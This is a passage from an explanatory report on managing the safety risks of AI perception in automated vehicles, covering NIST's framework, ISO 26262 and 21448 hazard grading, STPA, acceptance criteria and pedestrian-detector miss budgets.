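More seriously, the scale can give a nuisance the same score as a possible death. Suppose the dashboard always shows the speed limit half a second late. This fault is certain to occur (4) but minor (1), so it scores 5, the same as driving past a school bus while children cross. It also outranks distribution shift, which could cause a fatal crash but scores 4. Multiplying the ranks instead of adding them would raise the school bus to 6 and lower the late display to 4, but distribution shift would score 3 and still come last.

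Adding is not wrong in itself. If *f* is how often an event happens and *h* is the average harm each time, the expected harm is *f* × *h*, and

$$\log(f h)=\log f+\log h$$

Adding the likelihood and impact ranks puts risks in the right order if one step on either scale multiplies the risk by the same factor. If each step of likelihood means ten times as often, each step of impact has to mean ten times as bad. Minor and major impacts are only two steps apart, so a possible death would count as 100 times worse than an annoyance. Few people would accept that ratio, but they can fill in the register without noticing it.

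This example assigns explicit frequencies and harms to the same risks. **All the inputs are invented.** An annoyance counts as 1 unit of harm and a death as 10 million. The frequencies keep the profile's order of likelihood and differ by a factor of ten per step, so any change in the ranking comes from the harm.

| Risk | Events per million miles | Chance of death per event | Average harm per event | Expected harm per million miles | Profile's score |
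|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised school-bus sign | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Distribution shift | 1 | 1 in 2,500 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| Hidden sign | 100 | 1 in 500,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 6 |
| Late speed display | 1,000 | None | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |

The school bus moves to first, with 50 times the expected harm of the late display that used to tie with it. Distribution shift rises from last to second. The hidden sign drops from first to third, on the assumption that most hidden signs are speed limits or signs whose meaning the vehicle can get from its map.

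Parts of this ranking are sensitive to the estimates. If the chance of death from distribution shift were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 2,500, that risk would fall to the level of the late display. The school bus would stay first unless its chance of death were below 1 in 25,000. The main advantage of this method is that a reviewer can see which guesses the ranking depends on and ask for evidence about them. Sums of ranks also contain guesses, but reviewers can't see them. The method's weakness is that someone has to decide how many annoyances equal a death, and many people would reject any answer. A simple fix is to rank risks of injury separately from everything else.

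The original likelihood rating for distribution shift may also be too low. Carlton and Eshete describe distribution shift as misreading a sign because of vandalism, age or environmental conditions, and they rate it "unlikely". Yet they rate a fallen sign "possible" and a hidden sign "likely", and faded signs and heavy rain are at least as common as fallen signs. The robot policies in the LIBERO-Pro2.0 tests succeeded much less often under modest changes, which also makes "unlikely" hard to defend. Raising the likelihood one step to "possible" would increase the score for distribution shift to 5, which is in the high category.

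They also suggest that companies average experts' ratings. Suppose four experts rate a failure unlikely (1) and a fifth, who has seen it happen every week on the test track, rates it certain (4). The average is 1.6, which rounds to possible (2). This hides the experts' disagreement, which was the most valuable result of the exercise.

### Manage: what happens to each risk

NIST's options for a high-priority risk include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it, and Carlton and Eshete add watching it. They ask for a response plan for each of the six risks, out of 23, that score high or critical. They also suggest plans for lower-scoring risks that the company has chosen to mitigate, such as the cyberattacks.

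Both checks miss distribution shift, because it scores 4 and its strategy is to watch. They also miss failure to detect or identify a sign, which is the main thing that can go wrong with a sign recogniser. Watching may be reasonable for a rare problem, but somebody has to decide what result would make the developer stop watching and reopen the risk. For instance, a developer could have people label a random sample of signs every week and reopen the risk if the miss rate reaches twice its level at release.

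The response plan for a hidden sign combines the camera's output with satellite positioning and a stored map of signs. That should work well for a stop sign behind a tree, but it can't help with a sign on a bus or in a worker's hand, because neither is on any map. For those, the plan calls for model engineers to prepare for the situation and test experts to confirm in simulation and on the road that the system handles it. The profile sets no pass mark, so a company could consider this step complete after ten successful runs. The concern has proved well founded, since Waymo's robotaxis have passed stopped school buses in service.

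Another high-scoring risk is that people rely on the system so much that they don't notice when it fails. The plan includes a visible and audible alert to the user. This could work at Level 3, but a Level 4 robotaxi may have nobody on board to notice it, so the vehicle has to respond to the fault by itself.

If a risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it, the profile calls for decommissioning the function after a governance meeting and management sign-off. NIST is stricter, saying that development and deployment should stop safely where severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk. To do this, a company needs someone with the authority to stop the fleet immediately.

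### A test for each trustworthiness characteristic

A ranking depends on the measurements behind it, and measurement is the least developed part of the profile. Carlton and Eshete cover 16 of NIST's 19 subcategories under Govern but only 5 of the 22 under Measure. They ask for quantified results, simulation, physical tests and a comparison with human drivers, but let the company choose the metrics.

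NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should work reliably and safely, withstand attacks and other shocks, protect privacy and treat people fairly. People should also be able to find out who is responsible for the system, how it works and what its outputs mean. Each characteristic has a subcategory under Measure, and the profile covers only the one on explainability. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, so the tests below only illustrate what a developer could do, and all their numbers are invented.

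**Valid and reliable.** NIST calls for error rates measured on realistic test sets and suggests breaking the results down by type of data, which is especially important for rare signs. In a test set of 10,000 signs, 100 of them school-bus stop signs, a recogniser that misses 50 signs has an overall miss rate of only 0.5%. But if 40 of those 50 are school-bus stop signs, it misses 40% of that type. A useful test therefore sets a maximum miss rate for each type of sign, in each kind of light and weather within the ODD. It also counts each sign once, however many camera frames it appears in.

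**Safe.** A correct label is unsafe if it comes too late. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a vehicle that brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs about 53 m to stop, and half a second of processing adds 9 m, for a total of 62 m. If the system first recognises a stop sign at 30 m, the result counts as a success in an accuracy test, but the vehicle can stop in time only by braking hard. A safety test would measure how often the system recognises the sign at least 62 m before the stop line. NIST also expects the system to fail safely outside its knowledge limits, so testers should show it foreign, damaged and made-up signs and record how often it responds cautiously and how often it gives a confident wrong label.

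**Secure and resilient.** The profile mentions stickers that fool a model but not a person. Testers can put these stickers on real signs and measure how often the model's label changes. The result means little without a description of the attacker, since someone who has a copy of the model can design a much better sticker than someone who doesn't. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy, classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A test report could use the same headings. For resilience, testers can blind a camera for two seconds and time how long correct recognition takes to return.

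**Accountable and transparent.** An auditor picks 50 decisions at random from last month's driving. The company then has one working day to produce, for each decision, the model version, its training data, its test report and the name of the person who approved its release. The measure is the share of decisions for which the company produces all four items on time. This check is routine and inexpensive, and it would probably expose more problems than most documents about transparency do.

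**Explainable and interpretable.** Carlton and Eshete ask for documentation that is free of acronyms and clear to everyone involved. That helps people understand how the company built the model, but it doesn't show why the model called a particular object a stop sign. To investigate that, developers often use tools that highlight the part of an image that most affected the output. They can test the highlight by covering that part to see whether the detection disappears, then covering a random patch of the same size for comparison. If the model still reports a stop sign when the sign itself is covered, it is probably relying on the look of the junction and will fail where a stop sign stands in an unusual place. Even a good result explains only part of a large network. NIST asks organisations to document the characteristics they cannot measure, and an honest developer will often have to do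 that for explainability.

**Privacy-enhanced.** Before storing video, a company can blur faces and number plates. Testers then run separate recognition software on the stored video, have people check a sample, and count how many faces and plates are still identifiable. A second measure is how many seconds of video the company keeps per hour of driving. Both measures are needed because even a small failure rate leaves many people identifiable in a large archive.

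**Fair.** Fairness matters in reading signs, even though signs have no age or skin colour. If a city replaces faded signs sooner in rich districts than in poor ones, the vehicle will drive less safely in the poor ones. A developer can check for this by comparing miss rates by district. On fairness, the profile has only yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has reviewed the design for bias. Fairness matters more directly for pedestrian detectors, because the vehicle may hit the people a biased detector misses.

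### Do pedestrian detectors miss some people more often?

In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023; journal version 2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested this by running eight deep-learning pedestrian detectors from the research literature on 8,311 real street images. The image collections had no demographic labels, so the researchers added 16,070 for gender, 20,115 for age (adult or child) and 3,513 for skin tone. They then compared the share of each group that the detectors missed.

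The largest gap was by age, with a miss rate about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Detection at night also differed significantly between men and women. The first version of the paper reported a gap of 7.5 points between people with light and dark skin, while the journal version emphasizes age. The skin-tone comparison has by far the fewest labels, perhaps because skin is hard to see in a small or dark image. In some driving conditions the detectors were both fairer and more accurate, so a developer need not assume that making a detector fairer will make it less accurate.

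Children are shorter than adults and fill fewer pixels at the same distance, which may explain much of the age gap in detection. That explanation matters much less for safety than for judging whether someone was prejudiced, because the child is still in the road. A more serious reservation is that the study tested research detectors on single images. A robotaxi also has lidar and radar and follows people over time, so it may still detect someone missed in one image. The study gives developers a strong reason to check their own systems for the same gap, but it does not show how large the gap is in any vehicle on the road.

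A check like that needs more data than developers might expect. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 1,000 children and 20 of 1,000 adults at the distance where the vehicle has to start braking. The miss rate for children is 1.5 times the rate for adults, but the difference of 1 percentage point has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, so it could be chance. With 10,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 0.6 to 1.4 points, and the gap is clearly real. Few test sets contain 10,000 children at braking distance, so developers have to collect more examples or stage the scenes with child-sized dummies.

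### Privacy against evidence

NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict and that a company cannot secure them one at a time. The traffic sign profile contains such a conflict, although it doesn't discuss it as one. The profile requires the vehicle to send data about failures to the company over its modem so that staff can track incidents. It also lists the risk that the sensors capture details of bystanders' lives. It reports that the public expects companies not to share users' data without explicit permission, but a pedestrian on the pavement has no way to give or refuse permission.

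Safety investigators need the recordings. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because the vehicle had logged what it detected and how it classified each object. Video of the operator showed where she was looking. Without those records, investigators might never have found the unstable labels and the discarded tracking history, and the public explanation might have been only that the operator was distracted.

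Keeping data only around events, such as hard braking or a system fault, is a compromise that protects privacy but can lose the evidence of perception failures, which often trigger nothing. Suppose a robotaxi drives 16 hours a day and saves 30 seconds around each of ten events (again, invented numbers). It keeps 300 of 57,600 seconds, or about 0.5%, and deletes the rest. If it doesn't recognise a school bus's stop sign, it drives past smoothly and saves nothing. The company learns of the failure when the bus driver or a parent complains, perhaps days later, after the recording has been deleted.

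A better arrangement is to encrypt all recordings, delete them after a short fixed period, and let staff unlock one only in response to an outside report or an approved safety query. The period depends on how long complaints take to arrive. If nearly all of them come within two weeks, keeping the video for a year would add a lot of privacy risk but little evidence. Some laws require companies to keep data longer, such as the EU machinery rule that makes manufacturers keep data on certain safety decisions for a year. Companies can often meet such a requirement by keeping logged detections and decisions longer than the raw video. A log entry such as "pedestrian, 22 m, moving left" identifies nobody by itself, but the log omits any pedestrian the system failed to detect.

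NIST does not say how to settle such conflicts. It asks for a transparent decision that the company can justify in context. The profile's scoring makes that harder than it should be. Its scale defines a minor impact as little or no effect on end users, and bystanders are not end users, so a breach of their privacy almost automatically counts as minor. The two tables that rate this risk are also inconsistent. The risk is rated likely in one, which would give a score of 4, and possible in the other, which gives 3. Neither score would trigger a mandatory response plan.

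### Two ISO standards beside the framework

Two international standards, both published in 2023, also deal with managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard from which NIST took part of its definition of risk, so a company that already uses ISO 31000 will find the steps familiar. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. An outside body can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but not against NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 23894. The certificate covers how the organisation works, so it doesn't show that a particular pedestrian detector misses few enough people, and neither standard sets an acceptable miss rate.

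### The revision and the infrastructure profile

Version 1.0 of NIST's framework is under revision, according to the framework's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, so the text a developer adopts now will change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That would affect the subcategories on workforce diversity, which are the basis for the role of diversity experts in Carlton and Eshete's profile. The instruction does not mention fairness or bias testing, and it is unclear what will happen to the material on them. Developers can protect the important part of that testing by treating a higher miss rate for children as a failure of validity and safety, because no version of the framework is likely to drop those two requirements.

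NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, which *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced on April 7, 2026. One example in the note is autonomous robots and vehicles that combine several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers", which always respond to the same fault in the same safe way. Sheh and Stanley also want the profile to cover graceful degradation and rigorous testing. These terms are much closer to the language of safety engineering than those in the 2023 framework. The note invites comments but gives no date for a draft, so nobody can apply the profile yet. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on September 30, 2026, still lists the framework and the concept note.

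The page's odd title comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. A company that cites NIST documents in contracts or audits will probably see both terms used for the same thing.

### Who decides how much risk is too much?

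NIST's framework leaves risk tolerance to its users by design, because a threshold that suited a film recommender would be reckless for a car. This can make the framework look too vague for a safety-critical product, as in the traffic sign profile, but NIST tells organisations to follow the risk criteria that already exist in their sector, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves only where there are none. Carlton and Eshete, not NIST, chose the profile's additive score, and another company could apply the same four functions with expected harm or any other method it can defend.

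This defence works for the framework, but it is a weak one for a developer who goes no further. Carlton and Eshete set the risk tolerance for sign recognition at "low", which everyone can agree to because it rules nothing out. Two companies could both adopt it, and one could release a recogniser that misses one stop sign in 1,000 while the other requires one in 100,000. An organisation that profits from a release also has a conflict of interest when it decides how much risk other people should bear. Pedestrians and other drivers do not share in the revenue or take part in governance meetings, although NIST recommends consulting affected communities.

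NIST concedes that its framework may not be ready to use where people cannot yet specify a risk tolerance. For vehicles, developers can look to safety engineering for one, because it starts from how the vehicle could harm someone and can set a numerical limit on how often that harm is allowed to happen.

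## Finding the hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 help engineers find and grade hazards, but neither sets an acceptable number of deaths. The developer has to choose an acceptance criterion, which is the level of remaining risk at which the company may release the system. The developer then has to turn that criterion into requirements that a component such as a pedestrian detector can pass or fail.

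### Grading a hazard under ISO 26262

Failing to brake is harmless in an empty car park and deadly in front of a crosswalk. Engineers therefore pair each hazard with an operating situation and rate the pair on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 (easy to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible) and describes whether the driver or other people at risk could still prevent the harm.

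Together the ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard has a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut of adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management, and an event rated zero on any scale gets no ASIL. Only events with an ASIL need a safety goal, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains.

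If a vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian on a city street, the impact can kill, so severity is S3. Vehicles in cities meet pedestrians constantly, so exposure is E4. Controllability depends on who else could act to avoid the collision.

| Assumption | S | E | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver is supervising and can usually brake in time | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Nobody in the vehicle can take over | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
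| Nobody can take over, but the pedestrian can usually jump clear | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Nobody can take over, and the situation is "pedestrian in dark clothes, unlit road, heavy rain" | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | A |

The last row shows how an analyst could cheat, by dividing city driving by pedestrians' clothing, road and weather into hundreds of rare situations and never rating any of them above ASIL A. ISO 26262 forbids defining situations in so much detail that the ASIL is inappropriately lowered, but an assessor has to spot where this has happened.

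An ASIL comes from a sum of ranks, like the scores in the traffic sign profile, but it handles nuisances better. A speed display that is always half a second late injures nobody, so it rates S0 and gets no ASIL. The exposure steps are also roughly logarithmic, which makes adding the ranks defensible. E4 means more than 10% of operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E2 means less than 1%.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that inflates without a crash as ASIL D and the loss of both rear lights as ASIL A. The level sets how rigorously engineers must work. ISO 26262 sets target failure rates for random hardware faults but not for software, so it doesn't limit how often the software in an ASIL D braking function may fail to detect a person.

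No one has to add up the risks from separate hazards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that carmakers usually reduce each risk until it is reasonable on its own and then treat the vehicle as safe. A vehicle with 200 barely acceptable hazards could be judged safe this way. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends summing the risks.

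ISO 26262 does not cover factory robots, but the machinery standards grade safety functions in a similar way, by the severity of the possible injury, people's exposure to the hazard and their chance of avoiding it.

### When nobody can take over

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the driving seat may be unable to exert any control. *SAFARI* (2026), a test of how well language models perform hazard analysis, includes a simple rule-based program for comparison. That program instead assigns C2 when there is no driver, which lowers the result from D to C, as in the third row of the table.

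C3 is the better choice for a pedestrian because, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) notes, other road users often have little ability to control the event. A healthy adult who sees the car coming may jump clear, but a small child or a person pushing a bicycle probably won't. This judgement is evidently hard to reproduce, since the crude program in *SAFARI* beat 13 of the 18 language-model configurations on controllability.

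A C2 rating that relies on a human supervisor needs evidence that the supervisor is paying attention. An analyst could have rated Uber's test vehicle C2 because an operator sat behind the wheel, but the operator in Tempe was watching television.

Fixing controllability at C3 also makes the ASIL less useful for setting priorities. On a city robotaxi, nearly every fault that could make the vehicle hit a pedestrian rates S3, E4 and C3, which makes it ASIL D.

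### Scenarios nobody has thought of

Even an ASIL D process deals only with malfunctions. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. They describe a crash that didn't require any part to break. A robotaxi was following a long articulated bus. Its software detected both halves of the bus but tracked only the front, and the robotaxi drove into the back half.

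ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, summarises the two kinds: either the specification leaves something out, or the system cannot perform well enough. A triggering condition turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In an example from Koopman and Widen, a detector whose training set contains too few people in yellow clothing may fail to recognise a construction worker as a person. The detector always has this insufficiency, and the yellow clothing is the triggering condition.

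The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses at a marked crosswalk in daylight, and tests show that the vehicle stops | A worker in yellow crosses, and tests show that the detector sometimes misses them |
| **Unknown** | A person carries a large mirror across the road; the vehicle would stop, but nobody has tried it | The articulated bus, before the crash |

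Developers try to reduce both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. For a known one, they can retrain the detector, add a sensor or exclude the condition from the ODD, and then test again. They must search for unknown ones through varied simulation, road driving and studies of other companies' crashes, so that engineers can work on the scenarios they find.

Engineers again rate the hazards they find by severity, exposure and controllability. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. ISO 21448 therefore adds more failures to the analysis but no new measure of how bad they are. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) aims to add quantitative methods, drawing on civil aviation, which has numerical targets for serious failures. A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with errors inside the trained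 model.

Koopman and Widen mainly doubt that a developer can find enough of the unknown scenarios before release. Suppose there are 10,000 different hazards and a vehicle meets each of them once in 100 million miles (invented figures). It would then meet one hazard or another every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing would reveal about 100 of them, and fixing all 100 would reduce the overall rate by only 1%.

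The rate at which new hazards appear is a useful signal of how many remain. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo uses before approving a release. For high-severity risks, the company considers how often it still discovers new scenarios that could cause serious injury. In the example above, the hundredth discovery would come about as quickly as the first, a clear warning that thousands remain.

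### What STPA adds

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers decide which losses to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets, and look for commands that could be unsafe. Then they work out why the system might give such a command and write requirements to prevent it. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways a command can be unsafe.

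A robotaxi crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the kind of hazard this analysis can find. According to Koopman and Widen, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. Here, the command to analyse is "pull over after a collision".

| Type of unsafe command | What it would mean here |
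|---|---|
| The system does not give the command | The vehicle stays in a live lane and another car hits it |
| The system gives the command when it is dangerous | The vehicle pulls over with a person underneath |
| The timing or order is wrong | The vehicle moves before anyone has established where the person is |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The vehicle keeps going after it meets unusual resistance |

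Engineers next ask what would lead the software to give the command in the second row. It would have to classify the path as clear, which it could easily do if its sensors could no longer detect a person there. The vehicle must therefore stay where it is after hitting someone until the system or a human has confirmed the person's position.

A fault analysis could miss this, because the designers intended the vehicle to pull over. ISO 21448 covers the failure, but someone would first have to think of a person being under the car. With STPA, engineers find that scenario by asking the same four questions about an ordinary command, though this is much easier after the crash than before it.

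A sensible requirement in EU rules can leave the same gap. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires the ADS, after an accident, to aim to stop the vehicle and bring it to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue safely. Before normal driving resumes, self-checks or an operator must confirm that the vehicle is in a safe operational state. The clause doesn't require anyone to find the injured person. Other clauses require the protection of human life, so a vehicle that dragged someone would still breach the regulation, but an engineer who worked from this clause alone could easily program the pull-over.

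STPA can also cover people and organisations. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) lists design errors, human decisions and management among the causes it can include. At Uber, supervisors rarely looked at the video of the operators. Including the supervisors in an STPA diagram would have prompted analysts to ask what feedback supervisors got about the operators.

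For trained models, the diagram should also include the developers. Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to learning-enabled systems, including cars, ships, drones and collaborative robots, and only two modelled the development process as well as operation. Their version, DeepSTPA, adds data preparation and model training. An engineer who selects training images is then also a controller, and one unsafe action is to leave out images of people lying on the ground. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the STPA steps to policies learned by trial and error.

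STPA produces requirements but no probabilities, so developers cannot use it to decide when they have reduced risk enough. It works best alongside the standards. For example, *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) combines STPA with ISO 26262 for fully automated vehicles.

### Three ways to define "safe enough"

The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British health and safety law. It requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost far more than the added safety is worth. Suppose an extra sensor costs $400 per vehicle, or $4 million for a fleet of 10,000. If it would prevent two deaths over the fleet's life, the cost is $2 million per death prevented, and the company should fit it. If it would prevent 0.01 deaths, the cost is $400 million per death prevented, and the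 company can refuse. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) finds references to ALARP in UL 4600 and in PAS 1881, a British specification for automated vehicle safety.

The ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires companies to keep reducing risk where practicable, even after a vehicle outperforms human drivers. But ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a dangerous design could pass if no remedy is affordable. The company also makes the cost estimates used to judge what is affordable.

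Positive risk balance means that automated vehicles cause less harm than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017, along with other conditions. According to Koopman and Widen, it became the main criterion in the public safety messages of Waymo and its then competitor Cruise. Waymo uses broader criteria for its internal decision. Favarò and colleagues list twelve, including predicted crash rates compared with a human benchmark, obedience to traffic rules, cybersecurity and how often vehicles get stranded. They don't publish the targets, so an outsider can't tell how demanding the criteria are.

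The result of a comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers are used. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends using comparable rates for the vehicle's own operational design domain (ODD) instead of a national average. The European Transport Safety Council wants recent data for the particular area and service, and a target safer than the current level. The EU regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit and allows manufacturers to justify another measure. At an average of 30 mph, that limit is one death per 300 million miles. US drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, across all roads and conditions.

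The "competent and careful human driver" is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 use this standard, and China's new rules have a similar one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act refers to "careful and competent" drivers, and the government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes making their level of safety the minimum. When an earlier government proposed the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard and others because they doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

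Regulators are still deciding how to define this driver. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that would let manufacturers compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver, assess the vehicle's behaviour directly, or do both. Waymo has a reference model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict.

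The choice of reference driver can decide whether an automated vehicle passes. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 13 m to stop once the brakes are on. With a reaction time of one second the total is about 26 m, and with 1.5 seconds it is about 33 m. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, only the driver with the faster reaction stops in time. An automated vehicle that hits the pedestrian would fail when compared with that driver but might pass when compared with the slower one.

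The British government considered a numerical target but left it out of the draft because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results and crash figures become available only after authorisation. The draft instead proposes ten principles about behaviour, such as responding to hazards proactively. The EU regulation is more concrete. In urban and rural driving at up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who is crossing at no more than 5 km/h. This requirement is easy to test, but it would not have covered the Tempe crash, because the SUV was travelling at about 70 km/h.

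### Can a better average hide a worse risk?

Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet that halves total road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. Suppose human drivers would have killed 1,000 people, 180 of them pedestrians, which is close to the US share. With the automated fleet, 500 people die, 360 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else fall from 820 to 140. The fleet easily passes a test of positive risk balance, and the people who benefit are mostly those inside vehicles.

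This extreme case is possible only where pedestrians initially make up at most a quarter of deaths. If they made up 40%, doubling their deaths would alone put the total above half its original level. The average can still obscure smaller increases, or a higher risk for a smaller group, such as children or wheelchair users.

The objection shows that positive risk balance should not be the only criterion, though it is no reason to stop measuring the total. Supporters of the average make a serious point that rejecting this fleet would lead to 500 more deaths. But a developer usually has other options, such as making the vehicles drive more slowly where people are likely to cross, and would have little reason to use them if only the total counted. Pedestrians also never agreed to take on extra risk for the benefit of passengers.

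The evidence so far is reassuring about one fleet. The British consultation cites Waymo's results for 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. These figures don't separate children from adults, and they provide little evidence about deaths, because average US drivers would be involved in fewer than one death over that distance.

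Regulators have begun to respond. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that the EU regulation and an earlier UN regulation left unclear how developers should handle anything beyond net accident statistics. Britain's draft principles say that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This allows some increase, but the draft doesn't specify how much. Waymo has a separate criterion for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, but its final assessment is qualitative. A firmer rule would be that no group may face more risk than it does from competent and careful human drivers.

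The "competent and careful" standard protects pedestrians somewhat more than an average over all driving does, because an assessor can apply it to one situation at a time, so excellent motorway driving can't make up for hitting someone at a crosswalk. The standard protects children only if the tests include them, and the research detectors in Li and Chen's study missed children far more often than adults.

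### A miss budget for a pedestrian detector

A numerical criterion becomes useful to the engineers who build a detector once they know how often it may miss someone. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reserves a share of the total allowed risk for each hazard. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) starts from Swedish accident data, sets a minimum average time between pedestrian impacts at each level of severity, and uses the frequency of encounters to find the allowed chance of an impact in each one. The example below follows the same logic. **All its inputs are illustrative.**

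Let *A* be the allowance for deaths from missed pedestrians, 10⁻⁹ per mile. Let *c* be the number of pedestrian conflicts per mile, meaning situations in which the vehicle has to react to avoid a person, and set it at 0.02, or one every 50 miles. Let *d* be the chance of death after a miss, 0.1. The allowed number of misses per conflict is

$$m=\frac{A}{c\,d}=\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02\times 0.1}=5\times10^{-7}$$

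The detector may therefore miss one pedestrian in two million conflicts. Suppose it has five camera frames in which to find the person and misses them in 5% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of missing the person in all five is

$$0.05^5\approx 3\times10^{-7}$$

This is within the budget, and a mediocre detector appears to be good enough.

Now suppose that 1% of frame misses persist through all five frames because of something that doesn't change in half a second, such as dark clothing against a dark wall. The chance of missing the person throughout becomes

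$$0.05\times 0.01+0.05^5\approx 5\times10^{-4}$$

That is about 1,000 times the budget. It corresponds to one death per million miles, which is far worse than human driving. The detector still misses 5% of frames, so a test that measures only accuracy per frame would not distinguish the two cases.

Real detectors can miss the same object in many consecutive frames. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as a black surface that absorbs lidar pulses. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and had a 5% chance of occurring in each frame, the probability of 14 in a row would be about 6 ×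 10⁻¹⁹, which is low enough to ignore.

The obvious remedies barely help. Adding five more frames doesn't catch a miss that lasts through all ten. Cutting the miss rate per frame from 5% to 1% still leaves the detector at 200 times its budget. Driving slowly enough to halve the chance that a miss kills someone only doubles the budget, but the detector exceeds it by a factor of 1,000. To meet the budget with these frame rates, no more than about four in a million frame misses could persist.

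A second sensor could close the gap if it detected 999 of every 1,000 people whom the camera persistently misses. As with two redundant recognisers, the developer cannot establish this from overall detection rates, and has to test the second sensor on cases where the camera fails.

The inputs also need checking. If conflicts were ten times as frequent, the budget would shrink to 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the detector would exceed it even with independent frames. Developers often take such rates from human driving, but *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that these may not fit automated vehicles, which behave differently in traffic.

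A single budget can also hide the unequal risks that Koopman and Widen worry about. Suppose children are involved in 10% of conflicts, and the detector misses children at a rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ and adults at a rate of 10⁻⁷. The average miss rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the budget, even though the detector misses children 41 times as often as adults. If the same limit applied to each group separately, the miss rate for children would be about eight times the limit.

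## Specifying, training and checking the learned component

A miss budget limits how often a pedestrian detector may fail to detect a pedestrian. Engineers must then build a detector that stays within the budget and convince an assessor that it does. For road vehicles, the main guide to this work is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800. PAS stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

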